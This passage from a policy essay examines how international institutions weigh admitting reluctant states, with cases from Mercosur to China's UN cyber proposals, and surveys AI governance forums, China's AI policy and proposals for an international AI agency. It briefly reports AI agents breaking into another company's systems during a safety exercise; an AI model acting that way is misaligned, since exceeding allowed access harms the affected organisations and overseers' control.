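Multiplying both sides by (b + r)/h gives 1 + d/h < (b + r)/(a + r), and subtracting 1 from both sides gives

**d/h < (b − a)/(a + r).**

The left side is the harm from dilution as a share of the harm the state does anyway. The numerator on the right is how much faster the distance shrinks when the state is a member. If the distance shrinks by 5% a year outside the institution and 10% a year inside, and the discount rate is 5%, the right side is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The members should then admit the state if the harm from dilution would be less than half the harm the state already does. At these rates, the distance halves in about 14 years if the state stays outside and about 7 if it joins.

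| Case | a | b | r | Admit now if d/h is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership doubles the speed of change | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The same, but members care much less about the future | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Conditionality speeds up change outside | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Membership makes no difference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Exclusion drives the state away | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.00 |

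In the second row, dilution harms the members immediately, and they heavily discount the newcomer's later improvement. Governments that expected a technology to transform their economies within a few years might reason this way, since a reluctant member that improved slowly would improve too late to help them.

The third row reflects the European finding that reluctant governments changed their laws mainly when entry depended on it. Making entry conditional reduces the tolerable dilution by more than two-thirds, even though the state still changes faster inside. The row slightly understates the case for conditionality, because in it the state keeps reforming but is never admitted. In practice, a promise of membership works only if the members eventually keep it, and they would then also benefit from the state's faster change inside.

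The fourth row follows Downs, Rocke and Barsoom in assuming that membership does not affect how fast a state changes. If that is right, members have no reason to accept any dilution in order to change a state, though they might still want the state for its money or its market.

In the last row, the state drifts 2% further from the standard each year it stays outside. This is close to Clinton's warning in 1997 that isolation would make China more hostile. If he was right, the members should have admitted China even if the harm from dilution was nearly four times the harm China was already doing. Much of the argument over engagement was therefore about what exclusion does to a state. This is harder to study than the effects of membership, because governments rarely keep an important state out of everything.

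Nobody has measured these quantities for any institution, and the inequality does not show why a state changes faster inside. A member that obeys a court's rulings reluctantly counts the same as one that has come to believe in them, at least for as long as the court remains. A member can also move away from the standard after entry, as Hungary did after 2010. In that case b is negative, and early admission fails the test at any level of dilution unless the state would have moved away even faster outside.

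The inequality also implies that the members should admit the state either now or never. Harm and dilution both shrink in proportion to the distance, so the comparison comes out the same every year. Waiting makes sense only if dilution falls faster than the distance. Suppose that a state twice as far from the standard does four times as much damage to the rules, and that dilution would equal the harm at the starting distance. With the rates in the first row, the members would then do best to wait about 12 years, until the state had covered 44% of the distance. This would reduce the combined harm and dilution by only about 3% compared with never admitting the state, so the timing would matter less than the length of the wait suggests.

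The example of the 31 states gives a reason to expect dilution to fall in this way. A newcomer whose ideal has reached the current rule does not want to loosen it, even if that ideal is still far from that of the most enthusiastic members.

### Newcomers who vote for more newcomers

New members also help choose later ones. Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin built a computer model of this process in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*. Each member supports an applicant if it expects the applicant to keep decisions where they are or pull them in its own direction. Since these expectations can't all be correct, enlargement in the model depends on some members misjudging the applicant. A member is more likely to misjudge an applicant whose position is further from its own. A misjudged entrant then backs applicants close to its own position, and one or two such entrants can gradually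 shift the whole organization.

Founders with similar aims misjudge less, so their organization grows slowly and changes little. Founders whose aims fall into separate clusters tend to admit more states and end up further from where they began. According to the model, a diverse founding group starts with weaker agreement and is also more likely to admit states that will weaken that agreement further.

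Careful vetting helps only up to a point. Gray and colleagues note that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) gave Saudi Arabia 70,000 pages of accession criteria. But an applicant can hide its intentions, and even an honest one may later elect a different government.

Their example is Mercosur, the trade bloc that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991 with a pro-market agenda. After economic crises in Brazil and Argentina, Venezuela's oil made it an attractive partner. Some in Brazil also believed membership would moderate Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, who wanted to turn the bloc against American influence. A former Brazilian foreign minister called this a tremendous error: "They thought they could influence Chavez, but he can't be influenced."

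Paraguay's senate refused for years to approve Venezuela's entry into Mercosur. In 2012 the other three governments suspended Paraguay over the hurried removal of its president and admitted Venezuela while Paraguay could not object. Four years later, after Brazil and Argentina had changed governments, the founders suspended Venezuela, partly because it had not adopted many of the bloc's rules. Mercosur survived, but Venezuela's entry had set its members against one another. The episode also shows that a change of government in an older member can matter as much as anything the newcomer does.

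A new member can also make the others more cautious about admitting more countries. Several governments expected the North American Free Trade Agreement to grow to include all of Latin America. Gray and colleagues observe that Mexico's economic crisis, which came soon after the agreement took effect, turned opinion against further enlargement.

In a brief response to the socialization argument, Gray and colleagues accept that members may expect some socialization, but think enough disagreement will remain for members to prefer applicants like themselves. This is a reasonable description of how governments choose, but it doesn't settle how much newcomers change, because the theory gives each state a position and covers only how well others judge it.

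Enlargement can change an institution without diluting it. Southeast Asian governments founded ASEAN in 1967, partly as a common front against communism, and in 1995 they admitted communist Vietnam. By then the Cold War was over, and a region at peace with Vietnam was arguably better than an alliance against it. If a newcomer's influence improves the rules, d in the inequality is negative, which strengthens the case for admission.

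### Newcomers who bring their own norms

Xiaoyu Pu, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, described socialization as a two-way process in a 2012 article, challenging the usual assumption that institutions teach norms and newcomers learn them. As summarized in *Who will make the rules in tomorrow's world?* (Stuenkel 2012), Pu's argument is that a rising power joins the existing order partly because it needs to look legitimate, and adopts the norms it finds there. It then applies those norms in its own circumstances, which changes what they mean for everyone else.

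Human rights are an example. In openDemocracy's *Can China be a normative power?*, Pu points out that China had joined 27 human rights conventions and for 13 years had answered American reports on its record with its own reports on the United States, on subjects such as gun violence and racial discrimination. He acknowledges that some readers find these reports laughable. But a government that uses a standard to criticize others cannot as easily claim that the standard does not exist. China also puts economic and social rights ahead of civil and political ones, and argues that a country's duties depend on its level of development. If enough governments came to agree, the treaties would require less of a government that jails its critics, even if their wording stayed the same.

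Something similar happened to the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states may step in when a government fails to protect its own people from mass atrocities. China and India both rejected it at first, then took different positions on the 2011 intervention in Libya, when both sat on the Security Council. Fung, in *Rising powers and normative resistance*, calls China a "creative resister" that made tactical concessions while relying on older ideas of sovereignty. China pressed for strict criteria on the principle's use rather than blocking its development, and the result was a narrower principle that China could accept. Supporters of intervention would say this diluted the principle, while governments that feared foreign-imposed regime change would say it improved a dangerous idea.

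Brazil had less success with "responsibility while protecting", a companion principle it proposed in November 2011 to restrain states that intervene. According to Stuenkel, the idea attracted attention and then criticism, and Brazil's government retreated instead of answering. The president did not elaborate on it in her speech to the UN General Assembly the following September. Changing a norm takes years of promotion, and many newcomers will not make the effort.

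Stuenkel also doubts that rising powers want to overturn the existing order as often as their speeches suggest. Brazil's President Lula regularly denounced the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but also lent it money. He and other leaders of large developing countries wanted more votes in the IMF, which suggests they didn't want to destroy it. Angry speeches may be meant to please voters at home. Stuenkel objects to Pu that nobody can reliably tell in advance which critics want more influence within an institution and which want to destroy it.

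Other members also influence China. *China's regional forum diplomacy in the developing world* examines two forums that China set up, and finds that developing-country members increasingly contested China's position even though China had far more power than they did. The disputes were mostly about how the main administrative bodies and the decision-making process should work. A state that founds an institution and writes its first rules can therefore still end up adjusting to the members it invited.

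### Where China conforms

China has followed some international norms much more closely than others, and this pattern gives a rough guide to where a reluctant entrant will push back. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, explain it with two features of domestic politics, which they call centrality (how much an issue matters to the government's hold on power) and heterogeneity (how much important groups at home disagree about it). They apply the framework to issues including trade, climate policy, territorial disputes and control of the internet.

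Territory is the clearest example of a highly central issue. The Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to Taiwan, and hardly anyone with influence in China argues publicly for giving it up, so foreign governments can find little support there for a change in position. Arms control usually matters less to the party's survival. Johnston could trace persuasion and social influence mostly in treaties and forums that the wider public barely noticed, which fits this pattern and suggests that his cases favoured both processes.

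Climate policy involves more disagreement. Coal companies and the provinces that depend on them want different policies from city residents who breathe the smoke. China resisted binding limits at the Copenhagen conference in 2009 and supported the Paris Agreement in 2015, after air pollution had become a serious political problem at home. Foreign pressure may help one side, but coal towns can still fail to carry out a promise made abroad. In a case like this, national policy could improve without the institution having changed anyone's aims.

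Weiss and Wallace expect features of Communist Party rule to conflict with many liberal principles, but they think Party rule could coexist with an order that respected sovereignty and let governments keep markets under domestic control. Consistent with this, *Contesting within Order?* (2020) concludes that China accepts norms that let different kinds of state live side by side, but has only partly accepted norms that allow outsiders to judge how a government treats its people. China has also learned how international bureaucracies work and how to use them. A delegation's skill is therefore poor evidence of shared aims, and it can help the delegation weaken rules it dislikes.

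Weiss and Wallace also describe a drawback of enlargement that voting models leave out. China did so well under the existing rules that its success weakened support in the United States for preserving the system. Many American voters and politicians concluded that China was gaining at their expense, and in 2019 the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it could no longer hear cases. The United States had other complaints about that body, some older than China's membership. Still, founders who worry only about how a newcomer will vote may overlook how their own citizens will react if it prospers.

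### China's cyber proposals at the United Nations

The rules for conduct in cyberspace were still unsettled when China became powerful enough to influence them. American engineers and officials had designed an internet in which private bodies made many of the decisions. The best known, ICANN, manages the internet's address system and for years worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Governments could only advise it. In 2011 China, Russia and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, proposed a code of conduct at the UN that treated internet policy as a sovereign right of states.

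Hulvey (2023), in *Polarizing the United Nations*, studied whether other governments accepted this view. She defined persuasion as closing the gap between opposing preferences, and looked for it in votes on China's proposals and in speeches to the UN's open-ended working group on cybersecurity. The UN did not publish transcripts, so she used speech recognition software to transcribe recordings and assembled 1,622 speeches. She then used Wordscores, the method that Chelotti and colleagues had applied to the General Debate, to place each speech on a scale between China's speeches and the European Union's.

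Liberal states opposed China's proposals, other states supported them, and the two groups' speeches moved further apart over time. Hulvey also ran a survey experiment with diplomats to find out why. The results indicated that liberal officials were reacting against China's image more than against the idea of sovereignty, while officials from other states kept their support. The growing divide is hard to reconcile with the expectation that long acquaintance brings members closer, since these delegations had sat through the same debates for several years.

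The method shares a weakness with the European study, because China's and the EU's own speeches mark the ends of the scale. The votes support the same conclusion. Chinese money may have won some of them, so Hulvey's research design includes Chinese investment in each country's digital networks.

China did not need to persuade the liberal states. Hulvey points out that they are a minority of the UN's members, so a proposal that needs only a majority can pass over their objections. The General Assembly created the working group this way in December 2018, voting 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions, for a Russian proposal that China co-sponsored. Earlier talks were held in small groups of government experts. At the new group's first session, the Chinese diplomat Wang Lei said that all sovereign states could, for the first time, discuss the order and norms of cyberspace.

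This is better evidence of dilution by voting than of two-way socialization. The older members did not come to see the internet as China did, and many of the states that voted with China had probably always preferred government control. China gave them a proposal to support and a place to discuss it.

A majority could change the forum more easily than the rules. The working group adopted its final reports by consensus, in 2021 and again in July 2025, so the liberal states could block anything they found intolerable. The voluntary norms negotiated by the smaller expert groups survived, and Russia did not get the binding treaty it wanted. But from 2021 a single government could keep a company or campaign group out of the formal sessions by objecting to it, and Russia objected to many.

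## Do today's AI forums show states being socialized?

There is little public evidence that taking part in AI forums has changed any government's policy, and less that it has changed what a government wants. Open and selective AI forums have developed in parallel since 2023, whereas UN talks on cyberspace moved from small expert groups to a working group that any member could join. Many governments sit in several AI forums. They increasingly describe AI risks in similar terms, and some have set up new bodies to deal with those risks.

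### Who can join which forum

The most open forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 members may speak. The General Assembly created it and a scientific panel in August 2025 through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote, so no government had to take a public position. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals for three years. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

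The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host government decides whom to invite, and each summit produces non-binding texts that governments can choose whether to endorse.

China has started its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

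Two other forums are more selective. Government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the European Union and Kenya, but not China. The same year, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI. The combined partnership began with 44 countries, and new members must first accept the OECD's AI principles.

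The US-China dialogue has only two members. A history published by Fudan University traces it to a summit in November 2023, which led to one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks in May 2026. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, with the next exchange due by November.

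| Forum | Who may join, and on what terms | How often it meets | Do experts talk in private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 individuals appointed by the General Assembly | Works continuously until February 2029 and reports every year | Yes, while drafting |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, without conditions | July 2026 and May 2027 | Little, since most of the programme consists of plenary sessions |
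| AI summits | States that the host invites | Four times between November 2023 and February 2026 | Some, at side events and while drafting texts |
| WAICO | States that sign its agreement | Too new to have a record | Too new to have a record |
| Network of AI institutes | Governments with a testing institute or similar office, if the members agree | Roughly once or twice a year, with joint tests in between | Yes |
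| OECD partnership | OECD members, and others that accept its AI principles and win approval | Roughly twice a year, with expert groups in between | Yes |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Once in May 2024, with another round due by November 2026 | Yes, if both sides send experts |

### Which forums could change minds?

Persuasion works best in small, private and frequent meetings where newcomers listen to people they respect. The network of institutes and the OECD's expert groups come closest to this. Engineers in the network have tested the same models and compared their results, so a newcomer can learn from colleagues without having to defend a national position. But China belongs to neither, so its officials miss the meetings most likely to persuade them.

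The UN panel gives scientists from many more countries a chance to argue over evidence in private. Its members then have to convince governments that took no part in those discussions. The panel's co-chairs left policy recommendations out of its first report because they thought advice would politicize the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This may help the panel's authority, but it gives members less to urge their own governments to do.

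The US-China dialogue is private and very small, but its only round so far went badly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks drifted towards politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing valued the talks largely for steadying the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as specialized work on security risks. A two-member forum also lacks a mutually trusted third party like the retired inspector who persuaded Marta.

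The AI forums that include China rarely meet. An official who attended all four summits, the Geneva talks and the first Global Dialogue would have gone to six meetings in 32 months. During the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, Chinese diplomats met diplomats from the other nuclear powers every week.

Social influence needs a large audience and positions on public record, which the General Assembly can provide. In February 2026 it appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with Russia and China, Newsday reported. The United States had itself asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and one of its diplomats called the panel "a significant overreach". A government that feared isolation would have avoided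 such a vote, so the United States evidently cared more about some other audience.

### New bodies and borrowed ideas in China

China had rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for generative AI in August 2023, before the first summit, and its laboratories are among the best in the world. It is therefore an AI laggard only in some senses. It is unclear whether China would accept international limits on what its laboratories do.

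*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that show Chinese willingness to cooperate on AI governance, which might be evidence of socialization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to restrain advanced AI together, selected the statements because they show this willingness. The paper traces the willingness back to at least 2017, before most of today's AI forums existed. That helps MIRI's case for cooperation but weakens the case that the forums socialized China.

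In 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. This looks like mimicking, since it gave Chinese experts a body that foreign institutes would recognize as a partner, without requiring a new government agency. The association could still gain influence, as China's arms control specialists did after they learned to write working papers in Geneva.

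CnAISDA's leaders apparently didn't need the summits to convince them that AI was dangerous. They include the scientists Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Zeng signed a call to pause large AI experiments in March 2023 and a statement on the risk of extinction two months later. By October, before the first summit in November, Yao and Xue had written a paper on extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists. Like the European Commission officials whom Hooghe surveyed, the three had already formed their views when they arrived. The forums may still have helped them by giving Beijing a reason to want experts who could speak for China abroad.

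The evidence of specialist staff inside the government is thinner. China's disarmament ambassador submitted a paper on military AI to a conference in Geneva in 2021, so arms control diplomats were already working on part of the subject. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership committee, to the new dialogue with Washington. He would bring authority but not technical knowledge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and follow up on decisions.

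The most promising sign of socialization is the borrowing of risk concepts. After Bletchley, Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety, which sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Zeng sat on the advisory panel for its 2024 edition as China's representative. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a meeting of policy experts in July 2026 said that the same categories now appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking risks. If so, Chinese rules drew on the work of an international expert group, and Zeng could plausibly have introduced the ideas. However, the participants spoke anonymously, and a government can use a foreign classification without accepting any limit that foreigners attach to it.

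The idea that people might lose control of AI has also moved up the Chinese hierarchy. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said the world had to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". In 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Officials who want stricter safety rules can now quote the president, and it would be awkward for Xi to dismiss the danger later.

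Clare, Lu and colleagues (2025) identified potential common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents. Similar language in these documents does not show whether either side learned from the other, because two governments that face the same technology may reach similar conclusions separately.

### What the unofficial dialogues add

Scholars can meet more often and speak more freely than officials. Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, Bengio and Hinton. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including a ban on helping people build weapons of mass destruction and a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Such meetings satisfy most of the conditions for persuasion, because they are small and private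 and the speakers have authority in the listeners' own field.

Other dialogues approach the subject from economics or security. In October 2025, participants in an unofficial meeting on the digital economy agreed that AI poses systemic risks no country can handle alone, according to their consensus document (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a government might mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI might help small groups misuse biology. American specialists also worry about both dangers.

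It is hard to connect these meetings with decisions in Beijing. Yao and Xue are one link because they help lead CnAISDA, but that body advises and represents more than it decides. The most plausible success is the November 2024 agreement that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings, an American research organization, and Tsinghua had run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and the scholars involved could have helped make the agreement possible. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the simpler explanation that each government already thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

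### Has China given anything up?

China has not accepted any limit on AI that requires it to give up as much as the test ban did. On military AI, it seems to prefer texts that don't restrict what it can do. It endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI in 2023 but declined to endorse a more specific document the following year.

The latest understanding between Trump and Xi is also vague. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An army could meet that condition by having an officer launch an attack on hundreds of targets chosen by software. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written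 statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

Open models would be a better test. Chinese companies release nearly all their models for anyone to download and modify, which spreads Chinese technology but makes safeguards easy to remove. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see foreign pressure for restrictions as an attempt to hold back its industry. If China restricted a competitive model because experts had convinced it that the model was dangerous, it would give up something valuable. Researchers would still have to rule out a commercial motive, because participants in the July 2026 meeting said that Chinese companies were already moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

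### Other reasons for China's conduct

Domestic politics explains much of China's early regulation. The 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", and the party had controlled online speech long before foreign scientists warned about AI. Leaders who fear losing control of information have their own reasons to want AI they can control. They also want economic growth. A Chinese text published by Fudan University calls development and security "the two wings of a bird" and discusses AI's economic role before its risks.

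Status and competition fit China's conduct abroad better than persuasion does. WAICO gives China a headquarters, a founding role and a group of developing countries to speak for. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) gives a prominent place to open-source development and AI in industry. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times took Washington's interest in talks as a sign that it feared losing the AI race, especially after 28 countries had joined WAICO. People who think their side is winning may be glad to talk, but they have little reason to think they need to learn from the other side.

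China also has a material reason to be friendly. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warm welcome for Trump as a way to slow these controls. In that setting, China gives up little by offering to cooperate on AI safety. But the chip controls cannot explain all of China's support for AI governance, because China called for it years before the first major controls in October 2022.

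Events outside the forums may also have changed officials' minds. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point in the movement to restart talks. In July, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety exercise. Commentary from Tsinghua CISS cites the incident as a reason for sustained communication. Officials could have learned about these events from the news and come to take AI risks more seriously without attending a forum, so such a change would not by itself show socialization.

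Together, these explanations leave only a modest role for the official forums, which probably influenced how China classifies AI risks and presents its experts abroad. The timing of China's domestic rules, its interest in leading developing countries and its sudden warmth in 2026 all have more obvious causes.

### States with few rules or few experts

States without settled AI policies should be the easiest to persuade, as Ukraine's citizenship officials were in the early 1990s. In the UN's six months of consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. This suggests that many governments came for training, computing power and access to models. They may later come to share the experts' concerns about risk.

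WAICO appeals to these governments by promising to narrow the "intelligence gap" between countries. Participants in the July meeting thought it was mostly for show and said that few African states had joined. But ten of the 29 founders are African and twelve are Asian, according to the news site Arab48. Their stronger point was that China had so far helped other countries more through open models than through diplomatic commitments; a ministry can download a model without discussing its regulation with anyone.

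Kazakhstan shows that joining an institution can reveal little about what a state wants. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and in July it became a founder of WAICO. It can hardly have absorbed two rival sets of aims in a month, and more likely wanted good relations and technology from both sides. In November 2025 it had passed an AI law with risk categories similar to the European Union's. The law was a real change in policy, but it came before Kazakhstan joined either group and looks more like emulation of an existing law than an effect of membership.

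Other countries also belong to competing groups. Brazil and Serbia belong to the OECD partnership and signed the WAICO agreement. Many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models, a material incentive that would disappear if Washington withdrew the models.

Kenya is a better case for studying socialization, because it entered a technical forum with far less capacity than the other founders. It joined the network of institutes in November 2024 and took part in joint tests, including one of models in several languages, among them Kiswahili. The government published a national AI strategy in March 2025, but work on it had begun before the network was launched, with help from foreign donors, so the timing alone doesn't show that membership shaped the strategy. The tests probably taught Kenyan staff useful skills. To show socialization, researchers would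 need to know who wrote the strategy, what they had believed beforehand, and whether anything they learned from colleagues abroad was written into law.

### Powerful states that refuse

The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. If the Bletchley summit had persuaded any American officials, they had either left government or lost the argument at home. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. A refusal may therefore mean that a government wants stronger rules.

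American policy has been clearer since then. The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, although the head of its delegation rejected global governance of AI there. That month the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of it.

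The United States has nonetheless changed its domestic policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. The order followed the alarm over Mythos, not a request from any international forum. It gave the leading roles to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consultative role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff work with foreign testing institutes.

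### From signatures to policy

The incident channel between the US and China may soon show whether an agreement can change what governments do. The two governments have described its subject differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government announced one for "AI incidents". This difference is harmless, but other disagreements about the channel may not be.

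To use the channel, each government must find out about accidents in its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. They must also agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, and employ technical staff to handle alerts. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

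If China passed a reporting law to make the channel work, its policy would have changed. If it then warned Washington about an accident that nobody else had noticed, it would have accepted embarrassment it could have avoided. Even this could be adaptation, because a government may report an accident to avoid being blamed for an attack. Persuasion would be a more likely explanation if Chinese officials defended the practice to their own army and companies with the same reasons they gave the Americans.

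Nobody has yet published the kind of evidence on AI that Johnston gathered on arms control. A similar study would need attendance lists from AI meetings, to show whether the same people return, and a record of what attendees thought before their first meeting. It would also need to compare Kenya with a country that has similar resources but did not join the network. It would be easiest to start now, while many governments are still forming their views on AI and researchers can record those views before membership has had time to change them.

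## How could an AI agency admit unready states without being weakened?

An agency can let a state into its meetings without giving it a vote, access to secrets or the full benefits of membership. Several published proposals for an international AI agency separate these things, mainly to protect sensitive information or to keep a small group in control. Separating them could also let an agency socialize a reluctant state while limiting how much that state can weaken the rules.

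### Who could join under the published proposals

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, July 2026), two academics who had been involved in the UN's AI advisory body call for an agency that would represent the whole world. They argue that AI will reshape schools, hospitals and labour markets everywhere, and they expect many states, unable to regulate the most advanced systems themselves, to import rules they had no part in writing. In their view, a coalition of committed states could start the work, and the United States and China should not be able to hold it up at the outset. The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting but would not license every model, so a reluctant member would have fewer binding limits to weaken than in an arms control treaty.

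OpenAI has been less consistent about who should belong. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in May that the company supported a US-led body that included China. In June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), OpenAI executive Chris Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries". In July Sam Altman, the chief executive, published his own proposal, which reportedly argued from the example of the IAEA, whose members include rival powers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Two weeks later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) again wrote of "a democratic vision for AI".

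China's organization, WAICO, has the most open admission policy. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI bodies and agreements shortly before WAICO's founders signed its agreement. They found that no existing multilateral body combined the three features WAICO planned: admission for any sovereign state, no test of its values or political system, and a programme built around development. In their account, Western-led clubs accept a smaller membership to stay cohesive, while WAICO accepts weaker shared norms to attract more states. They also gave WAICO one point out of five for formal structures such as a budget and voting rules. Because WAICO has so few rules, new members can do little to dilute them, but they also have few standards to learn.

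The most selective design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan for governments to build artificial general intelligence together. The nine founders would be the United States, four countries with which it already shares intelligence, and four that are essential to making advanced chips. The author admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks a small group would agree faster. Other countries could buy shares and accept the rules. The author encourages China to join but does not make it a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

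Some designs combine wide membership with narrow control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban AI training above a fixed amount of computing. They want every country to join, because a single country outside could build what the others had given up. But the United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, each with a veto, and together they could amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. Scher and colleagues think that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that a treaty adapts faster when fewer governments have to approve changes. Newcomers could not weaken the treaty's rules, but they would have little reason to regard them as their own.

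*Article III*, a draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, shares power more evenly. Each party has one vote in an annual conference, which elects ten of the council's 15 members. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Because majorities decide most questions, a large group of reluctant entrants could eventually change the rules.

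*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) raises the usual objection to universal membership, that a large and varied group loses focus and struggles to agree. It suggests two tracks, with technical capability and experience in AI governance among the possible criteria for the first. Sixteen members might qualify, including China and the United States. Because these criteria would exclude states with little expertise but admit powerful ones regardless of their views on limits on AI, they would do little to keep an agency from being weakened.

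Kelley (2010), in *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations*, calls organizations that admit everyone "convoys" and those with strict entry standards "clubs". She concludes that the tools available before admission generally work better than those available afterwards. But the advantage varies by subject, so she suggests that governments build layers of institutions with different terms. An AI agency could create similar layers within one organization.

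### Observers and associates

Observers attend meetings and usually speak, but they have no vote and few obligations. Associates accept some obligations in return for some benefits. Both get most of the contact needed to persuade them, but neither can vote to weaken a rule. Ukraine's citizenship officials changed their minds in talks with European experts while Ukraine was still an applicant.

The Council of Europe let outsiders help draft its 2024 AI convention. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the drafters included the Council's observers, among them the United States and Japan, and six other non-member states. Five Latin American countries took part. Yet *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that no country of the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, had signed by July 2025. The convention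 had been open for only ten months, so this is weak evidence, but taking part in the drafting had not been enough to win quick signatures. Nine non-members had adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation by 2024, but it is not binding.

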